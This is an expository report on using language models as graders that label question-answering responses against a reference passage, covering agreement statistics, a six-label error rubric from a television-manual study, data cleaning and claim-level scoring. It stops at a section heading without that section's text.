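# Grading answers against a reference passage with a language model and a short list of error labels

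## The grading task and the terms needed to judge a grader

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, often answer questions from a document, such as a product manual, a company's policies or a page found by a search. Many developers use a second language model to check the quality of those answers. It reads the question, the document and the answer, and assigns a label such as "good" or "hallucinated". Much of the literature calls this second model a "judge". In this report, it is the grader, and the first model is the answering system.

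Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, graded answers about a Samsung television this way. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, received a question, a section of the user manual and an answer, and returned one of six labels, with a short explanation if the label was anything other than "good". Written as a function, the task is

$$g(q, P, a) = \ell$$

where $q$ is the question, $P$ the reference passage, $a$ the answer and $\ell$ a label from a fixed list. The list with its definitions is the rubric.

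Only the passage can support an answer, so the label always depends on the passage. Lewis and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it contains information that did not come from the manual, whether or not that information is true. A "good" answer can therefore become a hallucinated one when it is graded against a different section of the manual.

### Why counting words fails

A simple way to grade an answer is to compare its words with those of an answer known to be correct. Exact match gives a point only if the two strings are identical after light clean-up. The F1 score gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the graded answer's words that occur in the correct answer and the share of the correct answer's words that occur in the graded answer, so the score is low if either share is low.

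Exact match and F1 both reject answers that a person would readily accept. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes questions where the expected answer is "93.5" and exact match gives zero to a model that wrote "93.5%". In the paper's hand-checked sample, none of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, matched exactly. Across 1,288 answers from eight models, the average correlation with human labels was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of three graders.

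Other studies have found similar cases of correct answers marked wrong. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model writing "FBI" or "F.B.I." where the key has "Federal Bureau of Investigation". In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) noticed that exact match was marking down one family of models for writing dates in the British order. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, a correct answer with more detail than the key scored zero on both measures. Less often, a wrong answer is marked too generously. For example, "certainly not Paris" can earn credit because it shares a word with the key "Paris".

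*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why better string rules do not fix this. Grading means deciding whether an answer belongs to the set of all correct answers to the question. String matching works if that set has one member, but in ordinary language people can phrase the same point in too many ways to list in advance. Human experts can recognise correct answers without a list, but they are too slow and expensive for the volume of answers that developers now want graded. Multiple choice reduces the set to one by changing the task, so the model only has to tell the right option from the wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options alone, without the questions, and it still scored 83% on a popular two-option test.

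People turned to language models for grading mainly because the models can recognise paraphrases. *SeSE* (2025) compared automatic grades with those of two people on 500 questions. F1 grades matched the human grades 62% of the time and GPT-5-mini's matched 94% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 95% of the time.

The language model's advantage shrinks when answers are very short. *ListQA* (2026) graded 3,313 individual list items, and a threshold on ROUGE, another word-overlap score, did almost as well as a language model. The threshold scored 0.735 and the model 0.793, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human labels and 1 is perfect agreement. Word-overlap scores are therefore nearly good enough for a list of names, but they are close to useless for comparing an answer with a whole page of a manual. Even a good answer uses only a few of the page's words, and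 an answer that sends the customer to the wrong menu can use the same ones.

### A passage is not an answer key

Most research on graders uses a reference answer, which is a short correct answer written in advance, rather than a reference passage. Verga and colleagues write $J(a, r)$ for a grader $J$ that compares answer $a$ with a reference answer $r$, and $J(a)$ for one that judges the answer without a reference. The function at the head of this section differs from both because the grader has a passage to check the answer against, but nobody has marked the part that settles the question.

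With a reference answer, the grader only has to decide whether two short texts mean the same thing, which is easy for current models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that a model with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the true grades when it had the reference answer, scoring 0.97 on a chance-corrected scale like the one above. DeepSeek v3, which is about 400 times larger, scored 0.72 without the reference answer.

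Much of a reference's benefit depends on its being correct. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers for *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well graders picked the correct one of two responses. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions that it could not answer correctly. Correct references take time to produce, though, and the professionals needed about an hour to create and verify each question and answer.

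A passage takes far less work to supply than a reference answer, because the manual already exists. The television questions that Lewis and colleagues used came with manual sections but no human-written answers, so a grader could not compare responses with a key. Grading against a passage is more work for the grader, which has to find the relevant lines, work out what a full answer would contain, and notice when the passage does not contain an answer. That last case rarely arises with a reference answer, because someone has already supplied the answer.

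Some studies give the grader both a passage and reference answers. The grading prompt in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) includes a passage and a list of accepted answers, with instructions to consult the passage when the list is not enough. Ho and colleagues also tried both, and found that graders given the reference answer often did best without the passage. Some tests are built for graders that work from supplied text, such as ContextualJudgeBench, which *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes alongside the more usual kind. High agreement in a study with reference answers is evidence that a grader can recognize a paraphrase, but much weaker evidence that it can search a page of instructions for what an answer left out.

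### Support and factual correctness

The word "hallucination" covers two faults, which Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) separate with a pair of formulas in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. The formulas treat an answer $a$ as a set of claims $c$ and use $R$ for the reference, which can be a passage or a short answer. The notation $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts the claim. $F(c)$ means that the claim is specific, checkable and false. In either formula, a value of 1 means that the answer fails.

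$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=1 \iff R \not\models c \;\text{ for at least one } c \in a$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=1 \iff \big(R \models \neg c \;\text{ or }\; F(c)\big) \;\text{ for at least one } c \in a$$

The upper formula tests support, also called faithfulness. An answer fails this test if it contains any claim that the reference does not back. The lower formula tests factual correctness. An answer fails this test only if one of its claims contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable detail (a date, a name, a number) that is false. The two tests differ because $R \not\models c$ does not imply $R \models \neg c$, since a reference can be silent about a claim without contradicting it.

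Examples from Valjakka and colleagues, with a plain correct answer added at the top, show where the tests agree and where they part.

| Question | Reference | Answer | Support | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? | Paris | Paris | passes | passes |
| Capital of France? | Paris | Lyon | fails | fails |
| Capital of France? | Paris | Paris, founded in 1887 | fails | fails |
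| Colour of a clear sky? | Blue | Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean | fails | passes |

The last row is the troublesome one because the core answer is right and the extra detail is true, but the detail is not in the reference. Suppose a passage from a manual explains that the television switches itself off after four hours without use, and the answer repeats this and adds that the set still draws a little power in standby. The addition is true of practically any television, but it fails the test of support because the passage doesn't mention it.

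Whether it should fail depends on the task. For general-knowledge questions with one-word references, failing it seems unfair, and Valjakka and colleagues found that graders told to check whether the reference supported an answer failed many answers that people had judged correct. They accept that support is often the right criterion for summaries and for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds a passage and the model answers from it. In customer service, for example, a company can vouch for its manual, but a detail that is true of most televisions may not be true of this one.

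Support is also practical to test because a grader needs only the passage, whereas the human annotators in Valjakka and colleagues' study sometimes had to consult Wikipedia to settle a question of fact. However, an answer that repeats a misprint in the manual is supported but false.

Neither formula covers completeness. The answer "I am not sure" passes the test of factual correctness because it makes no false claim about France. A grader needs more labels to catch unhelpful or incomplete answers.

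### Counting errors and measuring agreement

Researchers judge a grader by comparing its labels with human labels on the same answers. In the simplest case, the labeler either flags an answer as faulty or passes it. Suppose a person and a grader each flag 20 out of 100 answers, with 12 flagged by both.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human flags** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
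| **Human passes** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 8 answers that the grader flags and the person passes are false positives, or false alarms. The 8 that the person flags and the grader passes are false negatives, or misses. Precision is the share of the grader's flags that are right, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Recall is the share of the faulty answers that the grader catches, also 12 of 20 here, though the two usually differ. Both figures depend on which outcome counts as "positive". If the sound answers are the positive class, the same grader's precision is 72 of 80, or 90%.

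Raw agreement is 84%, since the two give the same verdict on 12 + 72 answers. That sounds comfortable until one notices that a grader which never flagged anything would score 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both flagged answers at random, each at their own rate. They would both flag an answer 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both pass it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so $p_e$ is 68%. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, which means the observed agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

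Opinions differ on what counts as a good kappa. Verga and colleagues treat anything above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate. Agreement between people is probably a better yardstick. Two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues gave the same label to 271 of 300 answers, a raw agreement of 90.3% and a kappa of 0.808. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of people. Many papers report correlation instead, which is a less strict test because a grader that gives every answer one point too many correlates perfectly with the human scores without ever agreeing with them. Of the 54 graders in *Judge's Verdict*, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 reached human level on kappa.

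Kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number, and copes with missing labels. As Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, set out, it starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement that random labelling would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.50 on the 100 answers above. Krippendorff considers 0.80 or more satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 enough for tentative conclusions, and anything lower poor.

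By that guidance, the human labels in the television study are shaky. Three linguistics students sorted the answers into eight categories, and all three chose the same category 63% of the time. Alpha was 0.625, which Lewis and colleagues call substantial agreement, but it falls below Krippendorff's minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Alpha may be low partly because, with unordered categories, it treats every disagreement as equally serious, so "partial" against "good" counts as much as "hallucinated" against "good". Still, we cannot show that a grader is more accurate than the labels used to check it.

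Kappa and alpha can fall when faults are rare, as they often are, even if the grader is no worse at telling a faulty answer from a sound one. The grader in the table catches 60% of faulty answers and correctly passes 90% of sound ones. Given 1,000 answers of which only 50 are faulty, it would catch 30, miss 20 and raise 95 false alarms. Raw agreement would rise to 88.5%, but kappa would fall from 0.5 to 0.29 and precision from 60% to 24%. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa.

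Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, would not use kappa or alpha to choose a grader. They prefer the average of two rates: the share of faulty answers that the grader catches and the share of sound answers that it passes. The grader above averages 75% on both sets. They also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. That argument is less convincing for a task like the television study, where the "true" labels are a majority vote among people who often disagreed.

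Their own example shows that any single score hides the balance between misses and false alarms. Among 1,000 responses with 83 violations, one grader caught 63 and raised 133 false alarms, while another caught 47 and raised 69. The first has higher balanced accuracy, and the second has higher plain accuracy. Which is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which no agreement statistic measures. Valjakka and colleagues print the counts of false positives and false negatives next to every kappa, which at least lets readers weigh the two kinds of error themselves.

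## One label and a short reason: the six-label prompt

The grader in the tables above either flags an answer or passes it, which is enough to measure how often a system fails. To repair the answers, a developer also needs to know what is wrong with each one, such as whether it leaves out a step or invents one, because the two errors need different fixes.

This is the main argument for having the grader choose from a short list of named faults. The method also needs only one call to the grader per answer, and the list can include faults unrelated to truth, such as bad grammar. Lewis and colleagues printed their full prompt for the television questions and a second prompt that turns the grader's verdicts into corrected answers.

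### The prompt

The prompt begins with an instruction to assess each answer using the question and a section of the user manual. Six labels follow, each with a one-sentence definition. The last column of this table, which is not in the prompt, gives the repair that seems to suit each label.

| Label | Definition | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Good | There are no errors | None |
| Partial answer | The answer does not respond to the whole question, or leaves out important information from the manual | Add what is missing |
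| Answer not available | The manual does not contain the information that the question asks for | Replace the answer with a refusal, unless it already is one |
| Disfluent | The answer has grammatical mistakes or reads badly | Reword it |
| Hallucination | The answer contains information that did not come from the manual | Remove or correct the information |
| Other | The answer has some other type of error | Depends on the explanation |

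After the list, the prompt contains a request for a short explanation of any label except "good", then two worked examples, and finally the question, manual section and answer to be graded. The grader replies in ordinary sentences, with the label first.

These short definitions leave several decisions to the grader. They include no rule for an answer with two faults, such as a badly worded sentence that also invents a menu. "Answer not available" describes the question and the manual rather than the answer, so an invented answer and an honest "I don't know" could both receive it. The word "important" in the definition of a partial answer is also undefined.

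The worked examples partly clarify what "important" means. In one, the manual section says that the Universal Guide, a television app, searches for programmes, recommends things to watch, announces new drama series and works on a phone. The answer mentions only the search and is labelled "good". In the other, an answer about the Motion Lighting setting omits the menu path and is labelled "partial". A grader could infer that an answer may skip extra features but not the steps a customer has to follow. That seems a sensible rule for customer service, though the grader has to infer it from two cases.

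Neither example shows a hallucination, even though Lewis and colleagues built the pipeline to reduce hallucinations. The grader had only the one-sentence definition for that label. The human annotators who later labelled the trained models' answers also had worked examples of hallucinated and disfluent answers.

### From label to rewritten answer

The Motion Lighting example appears in both prompts, so readers can follow it from start to finish. The question is "Can I select Motion Lighting?" The manual section gives a menu path (Home > Settings > General > Eco Solution) and explains that Motion Lighting saves power by adjusting the brightness in response to movement on the screen. The answer to grade is "Yes, you can adjust the Motion Lighting to reduce the TV's power consumption."

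The example labels this answer "partial", with the explanation that it does not tell the customer how to select the setting and should have given the menu path. A grader that looked only for unsupported content would probably pass the answer.

The second prompt gives GPT-4o the question, the manual section, the answer, and the evaluation's label and explanation, along with an instruction to fix the problem in as few changes as possible. The rewritten answer in the example is the original sentence with the menu path added at the end.

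A bare failure flag would have been much less useful here. "Can I select Motion Lighting?" is literally a yes-or-no question, and the answer is yes, so a rewriter given only the flag might not have found the fault. The label "partial" indicates that something is missing, and the explanation identifies it. When the label is "other", the rewriter has only the explanation to guide the repair.

The same example also shows a weakness. According to the manual, Motion Lighting adjusts the brightness, and the viewer only has to switch it on. In the answer, the viewer adjusts Motion Lighting, and the rewritten version keeps that wording. The slip is small and perhaps harmless, but a rewriter that makes minimal changes to fix a reported fault will tend to leave unreported faults alone. Answers labelled "good" skip the rewriting step, so a fault the grader misses usually goes straight into the finished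 data. If the grader reports a fault in a sound answer, the rewriter can still leave the answer almost unchanged. The rewriting prompt allows for such false alarms by describing the evaluation as feedback about what the error "might be".

The finished data consisted of 534 training answers to questions about the television. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, had written them under an instruction to keep its answers short and conversational. Lewis and colleagues wanted to fine-tune the same model, or train it further, on these answers. Errors in the answers would teach the model to make more errors, so in a step they call cleaning, GPT-4o first graded each answer and then rewrote those it had not labelled "good".

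Cleaning took at most two calls per answer and was done only once, so the company running the finished system would not have to pay for GPT-4o or send it customers' questions. Checking each claim separately takes more calls. One of Lewis and colleagues' example answers, about getting remote support from Samsung, contains eight claims. Listing them in one call and then checking each in its own call would take nine calls, before any repair.

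### Faults that are not false statements

In the television study's human evaluation, annotators labelled 100 answers that Llama-3 gave before any fine-tuning and found faults in 25. They labelled 13 of these hallucinated, six partial and one disfluent, and the other five had some other fault. A grader that checked only for unsupported content would probably have missed most of the 12 that weren't hallucinated, although some of them would have been useless to a customer.

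The annotators' tutorial gives an example of a disfluent answer. A customer asks why the television smells of plastic, and the manual explains that the smell is normal and will fade. The answer is "The TV smells of plastic is normal and will go away over time." The manual supports everything in this answer, but a company would not want to send it to a customer. People assigned these labels, so they show that such faults occur but not that GPT-4o can find them.

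*RPRA* (2026) uses a more recent rubric that covers similar faults. Its grader rates each answer separately for inaccuracy, irrelevance, incompleteness, incoherence and bad formatting. Only the first of these concerns whether the content is true. The grader can mark an answer as both incomplete and incoherent, whereas a grader using the six-label prompt would have to choose one. This requires five judgements per answer instead of one, and a developer then has to decide which fault to repair first.

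### An earlier method: checking citations

The idea of cleaning training data with a language model came from a museum project. In *Mitigating Harms of LLMs via Knowledge Distillation*, Lewis and White (2023) set out to build a virtual tour guide for a science museum in Columbus, Ohio. They had ChatGPT write imaginary conversations between a guide and a visitor, using the museum's web pages and a list of frequently asked questions. ChatGPT was supposed to cite the source passage after each thing the guide said, but it left out the citation about a quarter of the time.

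Their first check dealt with the missing citations. They gave ChatGPT the guide's reply and the documents, and asked it only to identify where the content came from. ChatGPT had already failed to give the source when asked, but it did much better when finding the source was its only task. From a sample of 200 replies, Lewis estimated that it found the right document and passage about 97% of the time. About 200 replies had no source in the documents, and the researchers deleted these by hand or replaced them with a version of "I don't know the answer to that".

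The second check dealt with wrong citations. ChatGPT received the visitor's question, the guide's reply and the cited passage, and decided whether the passage supported everything in the reply. If it did not, ChatGPT searched the full document for a better source. About 600 replies still had no source. The researchers reviewed them and found that almost all were hallucinations, which they deleted, altered or replaced with refusals.

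Lewis then judged 100 random items before and after cleaning.

| Problem | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citation | 27 | 0 |
| Incorrect citation | 9 | 1 |
| Hallucination | 9 | 2 |
| None | 59 | 97 |

The "before" column adds up to 104 because four items had both an incorrect citation and a hallucination. Most of the improvement is in the citations, which the television study did not use, but hallucinations also fell from nine to two. Although the sample is small and the person judging it had helped design the cleaning, this is direct evidence that the checks improved the data.

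The benefit seems to have carried over to models trained on the data. Lewis and White fine-tuned T5-Large, a small model from Google, on the data at different stages of cleaning. They labelled the resulting models' answers to 100 questions, chosen because ChatGPT and the model trained on the fully cleaned data gave very different replies. The model trained on data from after the first check hallucinated in 13 answers, and the one trained on data from after both checks hallucinated in 6. The number of good answers rose only from 64 to 67. Scores for overlap with the source passages rose significantly after the first check but not after the second.

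The museum checks used ChatGPT to provide a source or judge support, and left the repairs to people. Lewis and White used a list of named faults only when they labelled the finished models' answers themselves. That list had separate entries for untrue information and for true information absent from the document, which the six-label prompt combines under "hallucination". They agreed on 91% of their labels, with an alpha of 0.873, far above the 0.625 of the television study. It probably helped that they had written the list themselves.

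### What cleaning did for the trained models

By 2025, Lewis and colleagues were using a language model both to diagnose errors in answers and to correct them. They tested the result by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on four versions of the 534 answers. For automatic evaluation, they used 50 test questions and measured FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that the passage supports.

| Training data | FActScore |
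|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.9077 |
| Uncleaned answers | 0.8798 |
| Answers cleaned by hand | 0.8810 |
| Answers cleaned by GPT-4o | 0.8966 |
| Answers cleaned by Llama-3-70B | 0.8202 |

Cleaning with GPT-4o did slightly better than cleaning by hand, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that the manual work may not always be necessary. But cleaning by hand raised the score by only 0.0012 over no cleaning, so matching it shows little. GPT-4o's cleaning raised the score by 0.0168, or fewer than two extra supported claims in every hundred, which could easily be chance with 50 test questions.

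All four fine-tuned models also scored below the untuned Llama-3. Human annotators rated the untuned model higher too, finding no fault in 75 of its 100 answers, compared with 70 for the model trained on GPT-4o's cleaned data and 69 for the one trained on hand-cleaned data. Lewis and colleagues suggest that 534 examples were too few for the cleaning method to make much difference, and that the data included too few refusals.

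The annotators found no fewer partial answers after training on cleaned data. They counted six from the untuned model, six from the model trained on GPT-4o's cleaned data and seven from the model trained on hand-cleaned data. These counts should have shown any gain in completeness from the six labels, which FActScore could miss because it measures only support. Adding a missing menu path, as in the Motion Lighting example, makes an answer more complete without necessarily raising the share of its claims that are supported.

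The cleaning may have affected length. Answers from the model trained on GPT-4o's cleaned data had an average length of 27.9, about 16% longer than the 24.0 for the model trained on hand-cleaned data. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to automatic cleaning packing in as much of the passage as possible, which is plausible because the rewriter adds detail in the rewriting prompt's only worked example. But the untuned model's answers were nearly as long, averaging 27.3, so perhaps the person trimmed the answers more than GPT-4o padded them.

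The most worrying result is that cleaning with Llama-3-70B made the data worse, even though this model is much larger than the one that wrote the answers. Llama-3-70B both graded and rewrote the answers, so the score doesn't show whether it chose the wrong labels or made bad repairs. Either way, the method depends heavily on the model that carries it out. Lewis and colleagues used GPT-4o for all further cleaning.

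Lewis and colleagues had more success with questions and answers written from scratch by language models. Llama-3 produced 416 pairs from 208 sections of the manual, and GPT-4o cleaned them. A model trained on these pairs reached a FActScore of 0.9211, with 82 of 100 answers free of faults. Adding 100 examples of refusals raised the figures to 0.9461 and 91, and the 91 was significantly better than the untuned model's 75. This is the best result in the study, but it cannot be credited to the grader, because they did not also train a model on the uncleaned pairs.

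Lewis and colleagues never compared the grader's labels with human ones, which is the largest gap in the evidence. GPT-4o labelled training answers, while the annotators used a different list of eight labels on the trained models' answers to test questions. We can therefore judge GPT-4o's grading only by its effects on a rewriter, a round of fine-tuning and a small test. A good grader paired with a poor rewriter could produce the same scores as a poor grader. The first author had already corrected by hand the same 534 answers that GPT-4o labelled, so comparing the corrections with the labels would not have been hard, and it would have given at least a rough count of GPT-4o's misses and false alarms.

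### Named faults in later systems

Nobody seems to have published a test of the six-label prompt with a 2026 model. Later systems still name the fault but use their own lists of labels, and some include tests of whether naming the fault helps with the repair.

The clearest support comes from Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*. They worked on systems that answer a hard question by searching several times and reasoning between searches. When an answer is wrong, a diagnosis model picks one of four faults and finds the first step where things went wrong. Each fault has its own repair:

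| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| The answer is right but in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer |
| The evidence is there but the reasoning fails | Reason again from the same evidence |
| A sensible search misses the evidence | Reword the search and fetch more passages |
| The search itself was misguided | Make a new plan from that point |

With one common question-answering method and an 8-billion-parameter model, this repaired 21.8% of failed answers, while running the system again repaired 12.2%. Diagnosis also repaired more answers than a rerun in the other five combinations of method and model that Jiao and colleagues tried, though in one the margin was only 19.8% to 16.6%.

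These figures probably overstate the benefit of naming faults somewhat. The system starts from answers that have already failed an exact match with a reference answer, so it doesn't have to detect whether an answer is faulty. Some of the repairs only change the form of a correct answer until the strings match. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of naming a fault from the benefit of locating it. It is still better evidence than the television study offers, because it compares naming faults with a fair alternative, a rerun, on the same failed answers.

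*Doctor-RAG* trained small, open diagnosis models on labels from Qwen3.5-Plus, a much stronger model. Lewis and colleagues had hoped that open models would become good enough to replace GPT-4o for cleaning, and training a small model on a larger one's diagnoses may be one way to achieve that.

Sorting failures by type is less clearly useful for choosing training data. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *TriageRAG*, did this without a grader. They gave a model practice questions with and without retrieved passages and checked its answers against known ones. This showed whether the model could answer without the passages, got the answer from them, failed to use the answer when they contained it, or received passages that lacked it. Each group of questions then got its own share of the training data. The method beat an existing one that treats all questions alike by 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points.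 But it beat random selection from the same pool by only 0.1 to 0.7 points with the smaller of two models, and by 2.3 points in the one comparison that used the larger model.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from questions whose retrieved passages lacked the answer, which the existing method filters out. When Varshney and Yadav removed their special treatment of these questions, accuracy on computer science questions fell from 68.2% to 61.9%. Random selection keeps such questions without having to identify them, which may explain why it did nearly as well. The television study's biggest late improvement also came from adding cases where the passage did not contain the answer. However, Varshney and Yadav trained their model to answer from memory in these cases, whereas Lewis and colleagues trained theirs to refuse.

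A label attached to the answer can also lead to the wrong repair. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, list 16 types of error, grouped by the stage of the system that causes them. In one of their examples, a user asks what sentences two defendants received, and the answer gives only one. This looks like a partial answer, so the rewriting prompt would try to add the second defendant's sentence. But the search had not found the passage containing it, so no rewriter working from the same passages could supply it, and the developer has to fix the search instead. The television study largely avoided this problem because its training questions came with the right sections of the manual, but a system that searches for its own passages could still face it.

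Some uses do not need the name of the fault. *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes imitation school answers that deserve full, partial or no credit. A grader sees the text, the question and the rubric, decides whether each answer follows its instructions, and discards those that do not. Discarding requires only a yes-or-no decision and avoids the risk of a bad rewrite. It makes sense when a model can easily produce another answer. Lewis and colleagues had 534 questions written by people, and discarding faulty answers would have meant either losing some of those questions or generating and grading new answers. For their 416 synthetic pairs, discarding would have been a reasonable alternative.

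The later work closest to the six-label prompt is *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026), which trains a grader to check single claims against a source. If the source does not support the claim, the grader names one of six errors and suggests a fix. The errors are an exaggerated number, a reversed negation, an overly broad claim, a wrong time, a swapped name or thing, and fabrication. *SEVA* justifies naming the error with the same argument given at the start of this section, that a system given only the verdict that a claim is wrong cannot determine whether to change a percentage, replace a name or delete a qualification.

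Their list is finer than the single label "hallucination" and could be more useful to a rewriter. But it covers only unsupported content, so an incomplete or ungrammatical answer would pass. The added detail also did not bring better accuracy. On a test of 1,590 claims, their 3-billion-parameter grader scored 69.0 on an F1 measure that combines precision and recall (not the word-overlap score described earlier). GPT-4o-mini scored 69.8 when asked for the same detailed output. Two larger graders that answer only yes or no scored 81.2 and about 84. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since they had about 5,000 examples and one of the yes-or-no graders had 57,000. They may be right, but for now a yes-or-no grader would be better for a developer who mainly needs to know whether a claim is supported.

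## Checking each claim in the answer separately

The grader in *SEVA* checks one claim at a time, so a separate step must first divide the answer into claims. Several widely used evaluation methods both divide the answer and check the claims, grading each claim rather than the answer as a whole.

Checking claims separately shows how much of an answer is unsupported, which a single label does not. The television answer about getting remote support from Samsung makes eight claims, and under the six-label prompt the right label is "hallucination" whether one of them is invented or all eight are. The grader's explanation may point to a fault, but the prompt does not require it to list every one. A grader that checks each claim reports that seven of the eight are supported in the first case and none in the second. It also shows which claim failed, so a developer can delete that claim and keep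 the rest.

The proportion of supported claims also helps when comparing systems. If a new version of an answering system makes one unsupported claim per answer where the old one made four, this proportion would rise, even though the share of hallucinated answers may not change.

### Split, check, add up

Min, Krishna and colleagues described the best-known version of the method in *FActScore* (2023). A language model first rewrites the answer as a list of short statements, each with a single piece of information. A checker, usually also a language model, then compares each statement with a source, which in the television study was the manual section. The score is the share of statements that the source supports:

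$$f(a,P)=\frac{1}{|C_a|}\sum_{c\,\in\,C_a}\mathbb{1}[P\models c]$$

Here $C_a$ is the list of claims in answer $a$, and $\mathbb{1}[P\models c]$ is 1 if passage $P$ supports claim $c$ and 0 otherwise. A system's overall score is the average over the questions it does not refuse to answer.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind this formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. A product manual can violate all three. It may give different instructions for different television models, and a customer who needs the menu path will care less about the claim "you should ask for remote support when you call".

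RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved passages, has a faithfulness score of the same form. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes another RAGAS score, for factual correctness, which uses a reference answer instead of a passage. It splits both answers into claims and checks each set against the other, so it can also detect omissions from the answer being graded.

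### Half marks for half-supported sentences

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every year to evaluate search systems, splits answers into sentences but no further. Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation received answers from 45 systems, with citations to web passages after each sentence. NIST's assessors compared each sentence with the first passage it cited. They chose "full support" if the passage backed everything in the sentence, "partial support" if it backed some of it, and "no support" otherwise.

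These labels count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Weighted precision divides the total score by the number of citations graded, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a three-sentence answer with one sentence fully supported, one partly supported and one without a citation. Its weighted precision is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and its weighted recall is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

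In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) mainly asked whether GPT-4o could replace human assessors. They collected 6,742 labels from assessors who had not seen GPT-4o's labels. The table gives the percentage of sentences with each pair of human and GPT-4o labels.

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: none** | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
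| **Human: partial** | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| **Human: full** | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 |

GPT-4o and the assessor agreed on 56% of sentences. Kappa works out to only about 0.33, although Thakur and colleagues call the agreement good. GPT-4o gave a more favorable label than the assessor on 31% of sentences and a less favorable one on 13%. On another 4,165 sentences, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%, probably in part because they deferred to that label.

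"Partial" was the least reliable label. When GPT-4o chose it, the assessors agreed a third of the time, compared with two-thirds for "full" and three-quarters for "none". In one example, an answer about Taylor Swift states that she became less naive and more discerning about romance as she matured. The cited passage quotes a source who thought she was "way less naive" after one break-up. GPT-4o chose "partial" and the assessor chose "none". Sentences are split into claims partly to avoid such half-marks. Splitting would help here because "less naive" and "more discerning" would get separate verdicts, but someone would still have to decide whether a remark about one break-up supports a claim about how she changed as she matured.

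The assessors were not always right either. An independent assessor relabelled 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the first assessor had disagreed. For the sentences from the first set, the new label matched GPT-4o's in 51% of cases, the first assessor's in 31%, and neither in 18%. Thakur and colleagues found that people sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of the sentence it was grading, or treated "police" and "security specialists" as equivalent.

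They conclude that a model could be a reliable alternative to human assessors. The relabelling is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it covered only the cases where GPT-4o and the first assessor disagreed. If we trust the independent assessor and assume that every label the other two agreed on was right, GPT-4o was right about 78% of the time and the first assessor about 70%. The true figures are likely to be lower, since two graders can agree on a wrong label.

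The evidence is much better for ranking whole systems. Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's and the assessors' rankings of systems was 0.88 for precision and 0.89 for recall, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. For individual answers, it was 0.47 and 0.54. Many of the errors evidently cancel out over a large number of answers. The system rankings are therefore good enough for a leaderboard, but averaging doesn't help a developer find and repair a particular sentence.

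### When one bad claim fails the answer

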